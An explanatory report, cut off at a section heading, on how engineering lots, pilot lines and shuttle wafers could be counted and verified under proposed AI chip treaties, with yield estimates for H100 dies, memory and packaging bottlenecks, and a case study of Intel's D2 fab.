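# Engineering lots, pilot lines and shared shuttle runs in AI treaty wafer accounts

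## Why experimental wafers are hard to count, and what draft AI agreements say about them

An AI chip treaty would be an agreement between states to limit or track the specialised processors that train and run large AI systems. No such treaty is in force, but researchers have published several proposals. Many of them rely on the fact that only a handful of factories can make the most advanced processors. If inspectors know how much those factories produce, a state will struggle to build up a secret stock. One way to measure their output is to count silicon wafers, the thin discs on which factories make chips, as they enter and leave production.

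Counting works well for wafers that a customer has ordered, but badly for those that engineers process to learn something, whether in trial batches, on research lines or in prototype runs that several chip designers share. These experimental wafers pass through the same kinds of machine as commercial ones and can carry the same chips, but they often have no buyer, no fixed sequence of steps and no expected output. A treaty could leave them out of the count, limit their number, or require the factory to report each one.

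### How a fab makes chips

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, which in advanced fabs are 300 millimetres across. A wafer start is the entry of a blank wafer into the process. Over the following months, the wafer goes through hundreds of steps, in which machines deposit thin films, print patterns onto them with light, etch away part of the material and repeat the process for the next layer. Wafers travel in lots, groups of usually up to 25 that move together under one identifier. A lot's planned sequence of steps is called its route, and the fab's software logs each step the lot completes.

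The patterns come from a mask set, a collection of plates that together hold the chip's design, layer by layer. A scanner projects each plate onto a small part of the wafer, called the exposure field, and repeats this until it has covered the whole surface. On standard scanners, the field measures at most 26 by 33 millimetres. Each complete chip on the wafer is called a die. Several phone processor dies can fit in one field, while a single die for an AI accelerator, a processor built for AI work, can fill nearly all of it.

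After the last layer, technicians test the dies, saw the wafer apart and send the working dies to a packaging plant. For AI accelerators, the plant adds high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of fast memory chips beside the processor. The share of dies that work is the yield. An inspector who knows the number of finished wafers, the number of dies on each and the yield can multiply them to estimate how many chips the fab has made.

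### A wafer account for one month

A wafer account is a treaty record that reconciles the wafers a fab has started, has in process, has finished and has scrapped. For any period the following must hold:

opening stock + starts = finished + scrapped + closing stock

The table shows one month at an imaginary fab. For each entry, the right-hand column lists what an inspector could compare it with if a customer had ordered all the wafers.

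| Entry | Wafers | Possible comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 60,000 | Last month's closing stock, and each lot's position on its route |
| Starts | 20,000 | Customers' orders, and the fab's purchases of blank wafers |
| Finished | 18,900 | Shipping papers, and receipts at the packaging plant |
| Scrapped | 900 | Earlier scrap rates for the same product, and the discarded wafers |
| Closing stock | 60,200 | A physical count of the lots in the building |

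Both sides come to 80,000, but that alone proves little, because a manager could remove 50 good wafers, add 50 to the scrap figure, and the account would still balance. The protection comes from the right-hand column, and a product order supplies most of it. If a customer orders 1,000 wafers of a known chip, the order identifies the mask set, and therefore the design. It also sets the number of starts, with a small allowance for losses. The route determines how long the wafers should take and how often they should pass through a scanner. The packaging plant has its own record of what arrived, and the customer knows how many chips it paid for. To hide the removal of wafers from this order, the fab would need help from at least one other company.

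*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which covers enforcement of US export rules, applies the same principle to data centres: inspectors can confirm that the right chips are present only if they have a record of which chips should be there. It also warns about relying on the host for that record, which is why documents from an independent customer are more reliable than those from the company under inspection. In 2026, US prosecutors indicted three men with ties to the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and one of them reportedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

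### Engineering lots, pilot lines and shuttles

A fab runs an engineering lot to develop or test a process, a product or a machine, rather than to fill a sales order. Engineers may divide the lot's 25 wafers into five groups and etch each group for a different time. They may hold the lot for a week of measurements, send some wafers back through an earlier step, or break others into pieces and examine the edges under a microscope. Without an order, an inspector has no quantity to compare with the number of wafers started. Earlier scrap rates don't help either, because the engineers may have planned to destroy most of the lot.

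Suppose that 1,000 of the imaginary fab's 20,000 starts were engineering wafers, and that these accounted for 700 of its 900 scrapped wafers. Scrap among the ordered wafers would then be 200 out of 19,000 starts, about 1 percent, and an inspector would notice if it doubled. But hardly anyone could tell whether 700 engineering wafers had been scrapped or only 650, a difference of two full lots. Many engineering lots carry only test patterns and would be useless to a smuggler, but others use the mask set of a real product, and some of their dies may work.

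A pilot line is a set of fab tools that a company or institute runs mainly to develop a process or make prototypes. It may have its own building or occupy part of a commercial fab. On a commercial line, an inspector can estimate what the machines should have produced in a month and compare the estimate with the declared output. The estimate depends on steady operation and a known route. Machines on a pilot line may stand idle for days while engineers rebuild them, and two consecutive lots may follow different routes. A low declared output is therefore expected whether or not the declaration is honest, so the inspector can't use the comparison to check it.

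A shuttle, or multi-project wafer run, puts several designs on one mask set and prints them together on the same wafers. Mask sets for advanced processes cost millions of dollars, and a shuttle lets designers share that cost. Shuttles have customers and orders, so an inspector can check the number of wafer starts, but that number doesn't show which designs are on each wafer or how many copies of each exist. One wafer may hold a university's sensor, a start-up's radio chip and a small AI accelerator. Customers usually receive dozens of dies rather than whole wafers, but the scanner prints every design in every field, so the run can leave surplus copies that nobody ordered.

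### Three rules a treaty could adopt

A treaty could exempt experimental wafers, cap them, or require the fab to declare them. An exemption leaves them outside the wafer account, so the fab reports neither their number nor what became of them. A cap limits how many the fab may start in a given period, with lighter treatment below the limit. A duty to declare sets no limit, but the fab must enter every experimental wafer in the account under its own heading, with its purpose and eventual fate. A treaty could also combine a cap with a duty to declare. Exemptions and caps are both research allowances, which are provisions that treat research more lightly than production.

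The rules fail in different ways. An exemption depends entirely on the distinction between experimental and production wafers, which the fab itself makes. A cap depends on the same distinction but limits how much a fab can gain by misusing it. A declaration rule keeps all wafers in the account, but an inspector still has to decide whether to believe an entry such as "scrapped after analysis".

An exemption would also weaken the account for ordinary products. A fab buys blank wafers for both experiments and production, and often exposes them on the same scanners. If inspectors measure total purchases or total machine use, they will always find more than the declared production, and the fab will always be able to attribute the difference to exempt experiments.

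### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text with commentary. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans AI training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and monitors those above 10<sup>22</sup>. To enforce these rules, the coalition would need to know where AI chips are, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the work of locating them.

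Under Article VI, which covers chip production, the technical body coordinates monitoring of facilities "determined to be producing or potentially producing AI chips and relevant hardware". Monitoring runs from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly. Where tracking is "not feasible or implemented", AI chip production must stop until the technical body declares that acceptable measures are in place. The Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". These limits would allow replacement of ageing chips and modest expansion, while preventing a stockpile that a state could exploit after leaving the agreement.

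Articles I to VII, which contain the definitions and the rules on chip production, do not mention research, pilot or prototype wafers. Scher and colleagues leave the precise definition of an AI chip, the definition of a production facility and the monitoring methods to unwritten annexes. Those annexes could include a rule on experimental wafers, but without one the general definitions would apply.

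Those definitions are broad. Article II describes AI chips as integrated circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", and adds hardware that users could effectively repurpose for AI. The test depends on the chip's design, regardless of why the fab ran the wafer, whether anyone ordered it or whether the chip has ever been on sale. An engineering lot that uses an accelerator's mask set would therefore produce AI chips, as would a shuttle with an accelerator among its designs, but a lot containing only test patterns would not.

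It is less clear when a die becomes a chip. A wafer halfway through fabrication has no working circuit on it. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that inspectors could recognise current AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialised components for multiplying matrices. But packaging plants add the memory later, so an inspector examining an unfinished wafer would have to rely on the circuit layout. Inspecting the layout is much more intrusive because it is among the designer's most valuable secrets.

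Pilot lines probably fall under the words "potentially producing", at least if their tools could make an accelerator. If such a line were not tracked, its AI chip production would have to stop, but its other experiments could continue. The third paragraph of Article VI may offer a way to avoid monitoring, because it ends the requirement once the technical body has satisfactorily overseen the closure or repurposing of a production facility. A state might convert a commercial fab into a research line and claim that monitoring should end. The technical body could answer that the line is still "potentially producing" AI chips, and the text does not settle which reading is correct.

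Scrap receives the strictest treatment. Article V treats broken, defective and surplus AI chips as functional until the technical body has coordinated certification of their destruction, and it forbids parties to destroy AI chips without oversight. If this rule applied to dies on a wafer, it would close the easiest gap to exploit in the account, because a fab could no longer remove a wafer by calling it scrap. But an engineer who broke an accelerator wafer without oversight to prepare a microscope sample would also violate the treaty. A workable annex would need a procedure for these samples, such as keeping the pieces in a sealed bin.

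A further complication is that Article II of the draft sets a threshold for clusters, meaning sets of chips that sit or work together. A cluster is covered if it has more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or memory. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre accelerator that performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Covered clusters must be kept in declared, monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues chose the threshold partly by considering training time. At 8-bit precision and half their full speed, 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. The group also expected few private owners to exceed the threshold, since 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025.

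The threshold applies to finished chips and does not exempt small production runs. Article VI requires monitoring of all new AI chips until they reach a declared cluster. A dozen prototype accelerators on a laboratory bench may never reach one, and Article V lets chips below the threshold stay outside declared facilities, provided nobody pools them or rotates them between sites to defeat monitoring. The text therefore covers the manufacture of a few prototypes but has no obvious provision for them afterwards. This gap is small for a shuttle customer with a tray of dies but larger for a whole engineering lot, because a single wafer has room for several times 16 large accelerator dies.

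Taken literally, the draft comes closest to a duty to declare, with an optional cap on AI chips of every kind. Because the cap would count chips, a working prototype would count towards it, but a wafer that engineers discarded halfway would not. Scher and colleagues included no research allowance, but probably not because they dislike exceptions in general. Article IV lets the technical body authorise carve-outs from the training limits for safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles, subject to a veto by the Executive Council. The draft has no equivalent for production.

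### Checking a declared fab

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) considers, among other cases, a declared fab that reports fewer chips than it makes. In Appendix G, Baker sketches how states could verify accounts of AI chips, mostly with methods that have a precedent in nuclear arms control. He offers the sketch to show that this could be done, and explicitly not as a policy suggestion.

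In an appendix, Baker lists three checks against under-reported production. Instruments on the chip-making machines or their power systems could monitor production levels. Inspectors could watch what the fab buys and look for undeclared manufacturing materials. Permanent monitoring at the gates could catch undeclared shipments. The appendix does not mention research or prototype wafers, so it gives no method for telling them apart from commercial ones.

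All three checks would still register experimental wafers, though some would be more useful than others. An instrument on a scanner counts exposures whatever their purpose, but engineering lots that repeat a step will make the count hard to convert into a number of wafers. Purchases of blank wafers give a ceiling on total starts, but fabs also use blanks to test and clean their machines. Checks at the gates are difficult because one person can carry a lot of 25 wafers, and experimental wafers may leave for legitimate reasons, such as analysis at an outside laboratory. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving certain missile plants, but they concede that chips are harder to inspect because their appearance reveals little about their function.

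Baker's discussion of chip destruction applies more directly to scrap. A state might report that it had melted chips but keep them, so he proposes either that inspectors attend the destruction, with unattended surveillance equipment as a backup, or that the chips be stored until they are obsolete. Storage would suit engineering wafers fairly well, because a fab could keep fragments and rejects in a sealed room for a few years, and an inspector would not need to be present whenever a wafer broke.

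For inspections in general, Baker relies heavily on random sampling, which he notes works when the violation involves many items and the compliant items are not vastly more numerous. Neither condition holds when a fab diverts a single lot. At 25 wafers per lot, the imaginary fab above starts 800 lots a month, so an inspector who examines 100 of them at random has a 12.5 percent chance of picking the diverted one. If the fab must declare its 40 engineering lots separately and the diverted lot is among them, an inspector who examines 20 of those at random has a 50 percent chance. This is an argument for separate declaration, although it assumes that the inspector would recognise the problem on seeing the lot.

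Nuclear safeguards have already moved partly from exemption towards declaration. Under older International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards agreements, states could obtain exemptions for small quantities of nuclear material. Baker notes that states which accept the later Additional Protocols agree to inform the agency about this exempted material. He also mentions reports that Yugoslavia and South Korea diverted material from safeguarded facilities in amounts far below what the system was designed to detect. Those amounts were too small to matter for a weapon. Whether a few wafers would matter to an AI treaty depends on how many AI chips could go uncounted without undermining it.

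### Fab checks in the other proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements, including the MIRI draft and a 2025 paper Baker co-authored. They found that three of the eight include inspections of chip fabs, six include some form of production tracking, and two include production caps. Their list of measures has no category for research, pilot or prototype wafers.

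The figure of three is probably a little low. Koopmanschap and Barten record no fab inspections for *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), but that proposal does include on-site inspections of suppliers and fabs to monitor key equipment and components. It also comes closest to a wafer account. Chipmakers would log "each wafer batch" in a tamper-proof digital ledger, and inspectors would compare the log with factory output and shipping data. Read literally, "each wafer batch" includes engineering lots, but the comparison would fail for many of them because a scrapped lot has no output and no shipping papers.

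Al Ramiah and colleagues also define the chips differently from the MIRI draft. They would set thresholds for a high-performance AI chip based on computing density, memory bandwidth or results on standard performance tests. An unfinished die cannot run a performance test, so a treaty that relied on test results alone might unintentionally exempt experimental wafers, a problem that defining chips by their design avoids.

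Koopmanschap and Barten credit three proposals with fab inspections, by Harack and colleagues at Oxford (2025), by Wasil, Reed and colleagues (*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024), and by Scher and Thiergart (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2025). Wasil and colleagues want inspectors to establish how many chips a fab makes and what kind. They suggest that floor area or the number of lithography machines could give an upper bound on output. Such a bound is informative for a commercial fab near full capacity, but it is far above the actual output of a pilot line that runs well below capacity.

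Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors check a fab's claimed manufacturing capacity and look for unauthorised production, with the help of cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits. It is unclear what would authorise an engineering lot. A product lot has an order behind it, but an engineering lot may have only an internal request from the team that wants the data. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives two examples of limits that fab inspections could enforce: a maximum number of chips, or authorised chip designs only. A fab could still make experimental wafers under the first limit. The second would restrict prototypes most, since a prototype is by definition a new design, and somebody would have to approve each accelerator on a shuttle before the fab made the masks.

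Koopmanschap and Barten expect that states could keep new chips inside a monitoring system even if a treaty applied to ever smaller clusters, because inspectors would follow every chip from fabrication onwards. Exempting experimental wafers would undermine that expectation, because some chips would start outside the system and be difficult to find later. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that facilities with around 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable when nobody tries to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. A facility with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive cooling equipment. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. Even so, a few diverted lots would supply clusters in the size range where their evidence for detection is weakest.

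Experimental wafers would be a minor worry on the day a treaty took effect. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a worldwide total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to an owner, and they estimate that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. A few experimental lots would add little to that gap. Such lots would start to matter once inspectors had located most of the old stock and new production had become the main source of unrecorded chips.

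## How many AI accelerators one experimental lot could yield

An unrecorded lot matters to a treaty only if it produces working accelerators. A lot of 25 wafers can yield more than a thousand or hardly any, depending mostly on how many defects the fab's process leaves on each wafer. The H100 is a convenient example because the MIRI draft measures computing capacity in H100s.

### Dies per wafer and yield

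The H100's die has an area of 814 mm², close to the 858 mm² that a standard exposure field allows. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is

dies per wafer = πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

where d is the wafer's diameter and S is the die's area. Dividing the area of a 300 mm wafer by that of the die gives 86.8. The term after the minus sign removes the incomplete dies around the edge, here 23.4. About 63 whole dies remain, or 1,575 on a full lot. Fabs also lose a narrow rim of each wafer. The research institute Epoch AI publishes a dataset on the components of AI chips, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a rim of 3 mm, which would lower the count to about 60.

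Many of these dies will have a defect, such as a dust particle or a broken line in the pattern. The Poisson yield model treats defects as points scattered at random and assumes that a single one ruins a die. The share of dies that escape is then

Y = exp(−S·D)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre. An H100 die covers 8.14 cm². At D = 0.1 it has 0.81 defects on average, and 44 percent of dies have none. That makes 28 working dies per wafer and about 700 per lot. At D = 0.5 the average rises to 4.1 defects, and only 1.7 percent of dies escape, which leaves about one per wafer and 27 per lot. Five times as many defects mean 26 times fewer working dies.

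Defects reduce the yield of small dies much less. At 0.5 defects per cm², 61 percent of 100 mm² phone processors would still work, so a fab could make phone chips quite well on a process that can hardly make an accelerator. The model also somewhat underestimates yield for large dies, because real defects tend to cluster, and a cluster that ruins one die leaves others untouched.

### Defects fall as a process matures

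Fabs rarely publish their defect densities, but both values are realistic. AnandTech's *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* describes anything below 0.5 per cm² as usually good, and gives 0.09 per cm² for the 7-nanometre process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors. TSMC announced that figure in 2019, and it describes the process three quarters after volume production began. The H100 uses a later process from TSMC's 5-nanometre family, which had fewer defects than the 7-nanometre process at the same stage of development.

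TSMC has shown how defect density changes over time for its newest processes, but has not given the values. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* describes a company chart of defect density in four process generations, from three quarters before mass production to six quarters after it. Defect density drops significantly as production grows. TSMC says it falls faster with high volume and a wide range of products, because engineers find faults sooner. A pilot line that runs few wafers should therefore improve slowly, unless it copies a process that a commercial fab has already debugged.

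The number of working dies a lot can yield depends on how mature the process is, not on what the lot is called. Engineers at a mature fab might run 25 wafers with the H100's mask set to test a new cleaning chemical. If the chemical does no harm, the lot yields about 700 working dies, as many as a commercial lot would. An engineering lot of the same size on a process with one defect per cm² would yield less than one working die on average.

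A fixed allowance of research wafers is an awkward treaty limit because the number of accelerators it covers depends on the fab's defect density. If that density fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the same allowance would cover 26 times as many accelerators. Inspectors might not notice, since fabs treat defect density as a commercial secret.

A poor yield also does not prove that a lot is experimental. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reports that CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, plans to begin producing an advanced type of memory although yields have reached only 20 to 30 percent. A state cut off from legal accelerators could have the same reason to accept a poor yield.

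### Partly disabled dies

A die with a defect can still be useful. The H100's design contains 144 identical processing blocks, but Nvidia enables only 132 of them in the main server version. A die with up to 12 faulty blocks can therefore become a full-specification H100, and one with more faulty blocks may suit a slower product. Only faults in circuits that the whole die depends on are certain to ruin it.

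If half of the die's area consisted of parts that Nvidia can switch off, only defects in the other half would be fatal. This would have the same effect on yield as halving the defect density. The table applies this illustrative assumption to one lot of 25 wafers.

| Defects per cm² | Share of dies without defects | Fully working dies | Usable dies, including partly disabled ones |
|---|---|---|---|
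| 0.1 | 44% | 700 | 1,050 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 310 | 700 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 140 | 460 |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 27 | 210 |
| 1.0 | 0.03% | fewer than 1 | 27 |

The gain increases with defect density. The number of usable dies rises by half at 0.1 defects per cm² and almost eightfold at 0.5. As a rough check, the 1,050 usable dies in the top row correspond to a yield of 67 percent, which is within the 50 to 85 percent of dies that Epoch AI assumes pass testing on advanced processes, with lower values for larger dies.

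In a wafer account, whether a die counts as "defective" depends on the standard the fab applies. Nvidia may reject a die with 30 faulty blocks because no customer would pay for it, but a state that wanted hidden computing capacity could still use the die's 114 working blocks.

### One lot compared with the treaty limits

If only fully working dies count, a single wafer would exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents at the lower defect density. At the higher density, exceeding the limit would take about 16 wafers, which is still less than one lot. At Epoch AI's median estimate of $17,500 for a 5-nanometre wafer, a lot costs about $440,000, less than the 2025 price of 16 finished H100s.

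Seven hundred H100s running at 8-bit precision and half their full speed would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the draft's upper limit for a training run, in about 17 days. The 27 chips from the poorer lot would need around 14 months. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which 700 H100s could perform in just over two months.

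The same lot would hardly matter under a looser treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that prohibit training only above 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and 700 H100s would need 46 years to perform that many. The case for counting every experimental wafer is therefore much stronger under the MIRI draft than under those two proposals.

A site with 700 H100s would draw about 0.7 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten note that sites of around 1 megawatt typically use air-cooled chillers, which also stand outside hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

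A cluster of 100,000 H100s would take about 3,600 wafers, or 143 lots, at 0.1 defects per cm². The imaginary fab in the previous section ran 40 engineering lots a month, so it would have to divert all of them for three and a half months, or one a month for 12 years. At 0.5 defects per cm², the cluster would take about 93,000 wafers, or 3,700 lots, if the fab used only fully working dies. Experimental lots could plausibly supply hundreds or a few thousand hidden accelerators, but they would be a poor way to build one of the largest clusters.

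### Accelerators with two or more dies

Newer accelerators combine several dies in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell generation pairs two large dies with eight stacks of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. If each die is about the size of the H100's, a lot with 700 working dies is enough for 350 Blackwell accelerators, and a lot with 27 is enough for 13. A four-die package would halve these numbers again.

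The calculation assumes that technicians test the dies before pairing them. If they paired untested dies, both dies would work in only 20 percent of packages at the lower defect density, and the lot would yield about 155 accelerators.

However, each Blackwell chip is more powerful. The B200 version performs about 2,250 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, or roughly 2.3 times as many as an H100. The better lot therefore provides about 800 H100-equivalents and the poorer one about 30. A standard server with eight B200s exceeds the MIRI draft's limit on its own. At the lower defect density, a fab would need about 287 lots to build 100,000 B200s, but only about 125 to provide 100,000 H100-equivalents. A cap on the number of accelerators or wafers would therefore loosen with each new design unless negotiators expressed it in computing capacity.

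### From a working die to a usable accelerator

Dies have to be packaged with memory before they can be used, and technicians normally identify the working ones first by pressing fine needles against the contacts of every die on the wafer and running a test program. That program normally comes from the chip's designer. Someone who diverted a lot without it could package all 1,575 H100 dies and see which ones worked, but at five memory stacks each, that would take 7,875 stacks. At the lower defect density, about 4,400 of those would end up attached to faulty dies.

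TSMC usually joins high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the processor with a method called CoWoS. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that the die and the memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with dense wiring, because conventional packaging can't fit enough connections. So a secret packaging line would need a supply of interposers as well as memory.

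Few chips fail during packaging once the process is running. At the yield reported in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026), a lot of 700 dies would lose only about 14 accelerators. A packaging plant therefore has less scrap than a fab in which to hide diverted dies, and an order that lost half its dies would need an explanation.

Epoch AI allows one to four weeks for testing and cutting the wafers, then about eight weeks for packaging, assembly and final tests. An inspector who finds that a lot is missing therefore has two or three months before the lot's dies could be running in a data centre. Final testing may also leave more evidence with newer chips, since Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as the H100's generation, according to Tom's Hardware.

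Boards and power supplies are a weaker barrier. Epoch AI estimates that these parts cost roughly $250 to $800 per chip, and many electronics companies can make them. A thief would have more trouble with software, because Nvidia's processors load only firmware that Nvidia has signed. A state whose own chip designer took part in the diversion would not have this problem, because the designer could supply the firmware, drivers and test program.

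### Who supplies memory and packaging

Three companies make almost all HBM. For the second quarter of 2026, Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50 percent of the market, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent. A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64 percent and Samsung 15 percent. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that all three had effectively sold out and expected the shortage to last through 2027.

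Packaging is even more concentrated. According to industry estimates used by Epoch AI, TSMC could process 65,000 to 75,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware puts TSMC's monthly capacity in 2026 at over 106,000. UDN's *台積電 CoWoS 產能擴產仍無法跟上 AI 需求 訂單外溢非台積電陣營*, a Taiwanese news report, gives a figure of 130,000, but for the end of that year.

HBM production and advanced packaging are better places to look for AI chips than the fab. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic wafers. An extra HBM stack is therefore very probably meant for an AI accelerator, while an extra wafer in a fab could belong to a phone maker. The treaty notes on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence, propose monitoring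 HBM production along with logic dies, packaging, testing and server assembly.

Packaging records are not fully independent of fab records, however, because TSMC runs both the fabs and the CoWoS lines. A manager who wanted to hide a lot might not need help from another company. Memory records are usually a better check, because SK Hynix and Micron keep their own books and don't make the processors. Samsung is an exception, since it makes processors and HBM and offers advanced packaging.

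### Whether these bottlenecks would catch a diverted lot

Shortages alone would not stop anyone from finishing 700 dies. An H100 package has room for the processor and six memory stacks, although Nvidia installs only five. If each stack measures 11 by 11 mm, as Epoch AI assumes, the processor and all six positions cover about 1,540 mm², and the formula for dies per wafer gives roughly 29 packages per CoWoS wafer. The whole lot would take about 24 of these wafers, or about ten minutes of TSMC's capacity at 106,000 wafers a month.

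The lot would need 3,500 memory stacks, or 56,000 gigabytes. The stacks would cost between $670,000 and $840,000 at the $12 to $15 per gigabyte that Epoch AI gives for HBM2e, an older type. In the first quarter of 2025, Epoch AI could not attribute about $940 million of HBM supply to any of the four designers it tracks. Even the memory for 100,000 H100s, at around $100 million to $120 million, would be too small to stand out in that remainder. Inspectors would therefore have to follow individual stacks from the memory maker to the packaging plant rather than rely on market totals.

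HBM stacks made before the treaty would escape that kind of tracking unless states declared them. Epoch AI writes that Samsung shipped about seven million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new US export controls took effect. One in 2,000 of those stacks would be enough for the H100s from one wafer lot. Many were probably HBM2e, which Nvidia used in one version of the H100, so they could still be useful. They would not work with Blackwell dies, which need the newer HBM3E, so an old stockpile becomes less of a problem as designs change.

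China may also develop its own source of HBM. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) finds that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume. But CXMT's HBM3E is reportedly in risk production, an early run before the process is fully qualified, and Huawei designs its own HBM without saying who manufactures it. If CXMT's yield of 20 to 30 percent applies to finished stacks, it would need to start about 12,000 to 17,500 stacks to get 3,500 good ones. A government could afford that, though it would be expensive for a business. Experimental memory lots would then create the same accounting problem as experimental processor lots.

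Packaging is also spreading to more companies, though Koopmanschap and Barten consider the supply chain unlikely to disperse in the coming years, and TSMC's share remains large. DIGITIMES, cited in UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*, expects TSMC to package 85.8 percent of the 26 million high-end cloud accelerators shipped in 2027. But it also expects demand for CoWoS-like packaging at ASE and Amkor to reach 466,000 wafers that year, 5.5 times the 2026 level, mostly because of server processors. Amazon plans to use Intel's packaging for some of its AI chips in 2027. Inspectors would have to keep records at each additional plant that can join HBM to a processor.

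A treaty that tracked every HBM stack and every packaging job would have a good chance of catching a few hundred diverted dies, provided that states had declared their old memory stocks and the memory maker was not part of the scheme. Without such tracking, the dies would probably go undetected. The odds would be much the same for a few thousand dies, since 5,000 H100s need only about seven lots (at the lower defect density), 25,000 HBM stacks and 170 CoWoS wafers. The larger number would mainly raise the risk that somebody reveals the scheme, because more shipments and more weeks of work would involve more people.

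## Intel's D2 fab and its limit on experimental wafers

In the late 1990s, Intel's D2 fab in Santa Clara, California, limited how many experimental wafers could be inside it at one time. The limit was an internal scheduling rule, but it worked much like a cap that a treaty might set. *Increasing Experiment Velocity in a Production Environment* (Rastogi 1999), an MIT master's thesis based on six months at the fab, describes the limit and a way for engineers to get around it.

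### Experiments and products on the same tools

D2 was the smaller of Intel's two development fabs. Its engineers developed new processes from early trials until a full-scale fab could take over. During Rastogi's stay they were working on two generations of flash memory, and the fab also made Pentium II processors for sale. Intel had designed all three processes to run on the same equipment. In the previous year, 75 percent of the people in the fab had worked on production, and Rastogi estimated that experiments made up only 10 percent of what went through it.

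She gives three reasons why a development fab made products. A heavy load of products helped engineers develop each process under conditions close to those of the fabs that would later use it. It also kept the staff working at the pace of a commercial fab. Finally, Intel rated its fabs by cost per wafer, wafer starts and yield. D2's small size made its cost per wafer hard to keep down, and starting more wafers helped to lower it.

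Intel's arrangement was common. According to Crist and Uzsoy's *Prioritising production and engineering lots in wafer fabrication facilities* (2011), most fabs run production and engineering lots on the same equipment because it costs so much, and production and engineering staff often argue over who gets to use it. Some institutes run dedicated research lines, but a treaty could not assume that experiments and products would be in separate buildings.

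### How an experiment entered the fab

An engineer at D2 began by writing a split table, which showed which wafers in a lot would receive which treatment. This took between an hour and a week. A group called Integration then turned the table into a route by adding, removing or changing steps in the standard one. Its staff requested any special mask plates, collected signatures from the engineers responsible for the affected machines, and passed the package to a group that entered it into Workstream, the software that tracked lots through the fab.

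A review committee met on Wednesday afternoons to check that each lot matched its route and that the planned splits and merges made sense. Once the committee approved a lot, the production control group checked whether the limit left room for its wafers. If it did, the group chose the blank wafers, marked the lot number on them and started the lot that day.

The preparation took two days to a week, and engineers had to repeat it whenever they changed the experiment. Although an engineering lot at D2 had no customer, it therefore had a start request, a split table, a modified route and a committee decision, which an inspector could compare with the wafers. The company under inspection would supply all these documents, but forging a consistent set after the fact is harder than changing one scrap figure.

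The quality of these records varied. Integration sometimes received "nothing but a scrap of paper with scribbles" instead of a split table. Temporary experimental steps had no written specifications, because a specification stayed in the system permanently once created. Some engineers also tried to bypass the procedure. Rastogi recommended fewer signatures and wanted engineers to enter more of their own experiments. These changes would have saved time at the fab but left an inspector with fewer independent signatures to check.

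Managers in photolithography, the department that prints patterns on wafers, hoped to reduce mistakes by making experiments look so much like production that technicians would hardly notice them. Rastogi helped write a common format for the department's lots, which also required a special-processing flag in the software for every experiment. Until then, whoever set up an experiment had decided whether to use the flag. A treaty could require something similar, since a fab that doesn't mark its experiments consistently can't produce a reliable list of them.

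Once a lot was in the fab, its priority determined how quickly it moved.

| Priority | Lots at D2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | Lots for which the fab would keep a machine free |
| 2 | Lots with the second-highest speed target |
| 3 | Most experiments |
| 4 | Monitor wafers, which engineers use to check the process |
| 6 | Products |

In 1998, staff had to move a priority 3 lot to the front of the queue once it had waited six hours at a machine. The fab was also trying a 12-hour limit. Rastogi simulated the seven scanners that printed the five most critical layers and found that experiments waited 5.2 hours on average if lots took turns, but 3.1 hours if experiments always went first. Putting experiments first raised the average wait for products only from 3.2 to 3.8 hours. She recommended giving experiments high priority. Their priority also affects how many can pass through a fab under a limit like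 D2's.

### The ceiling on wafers in process

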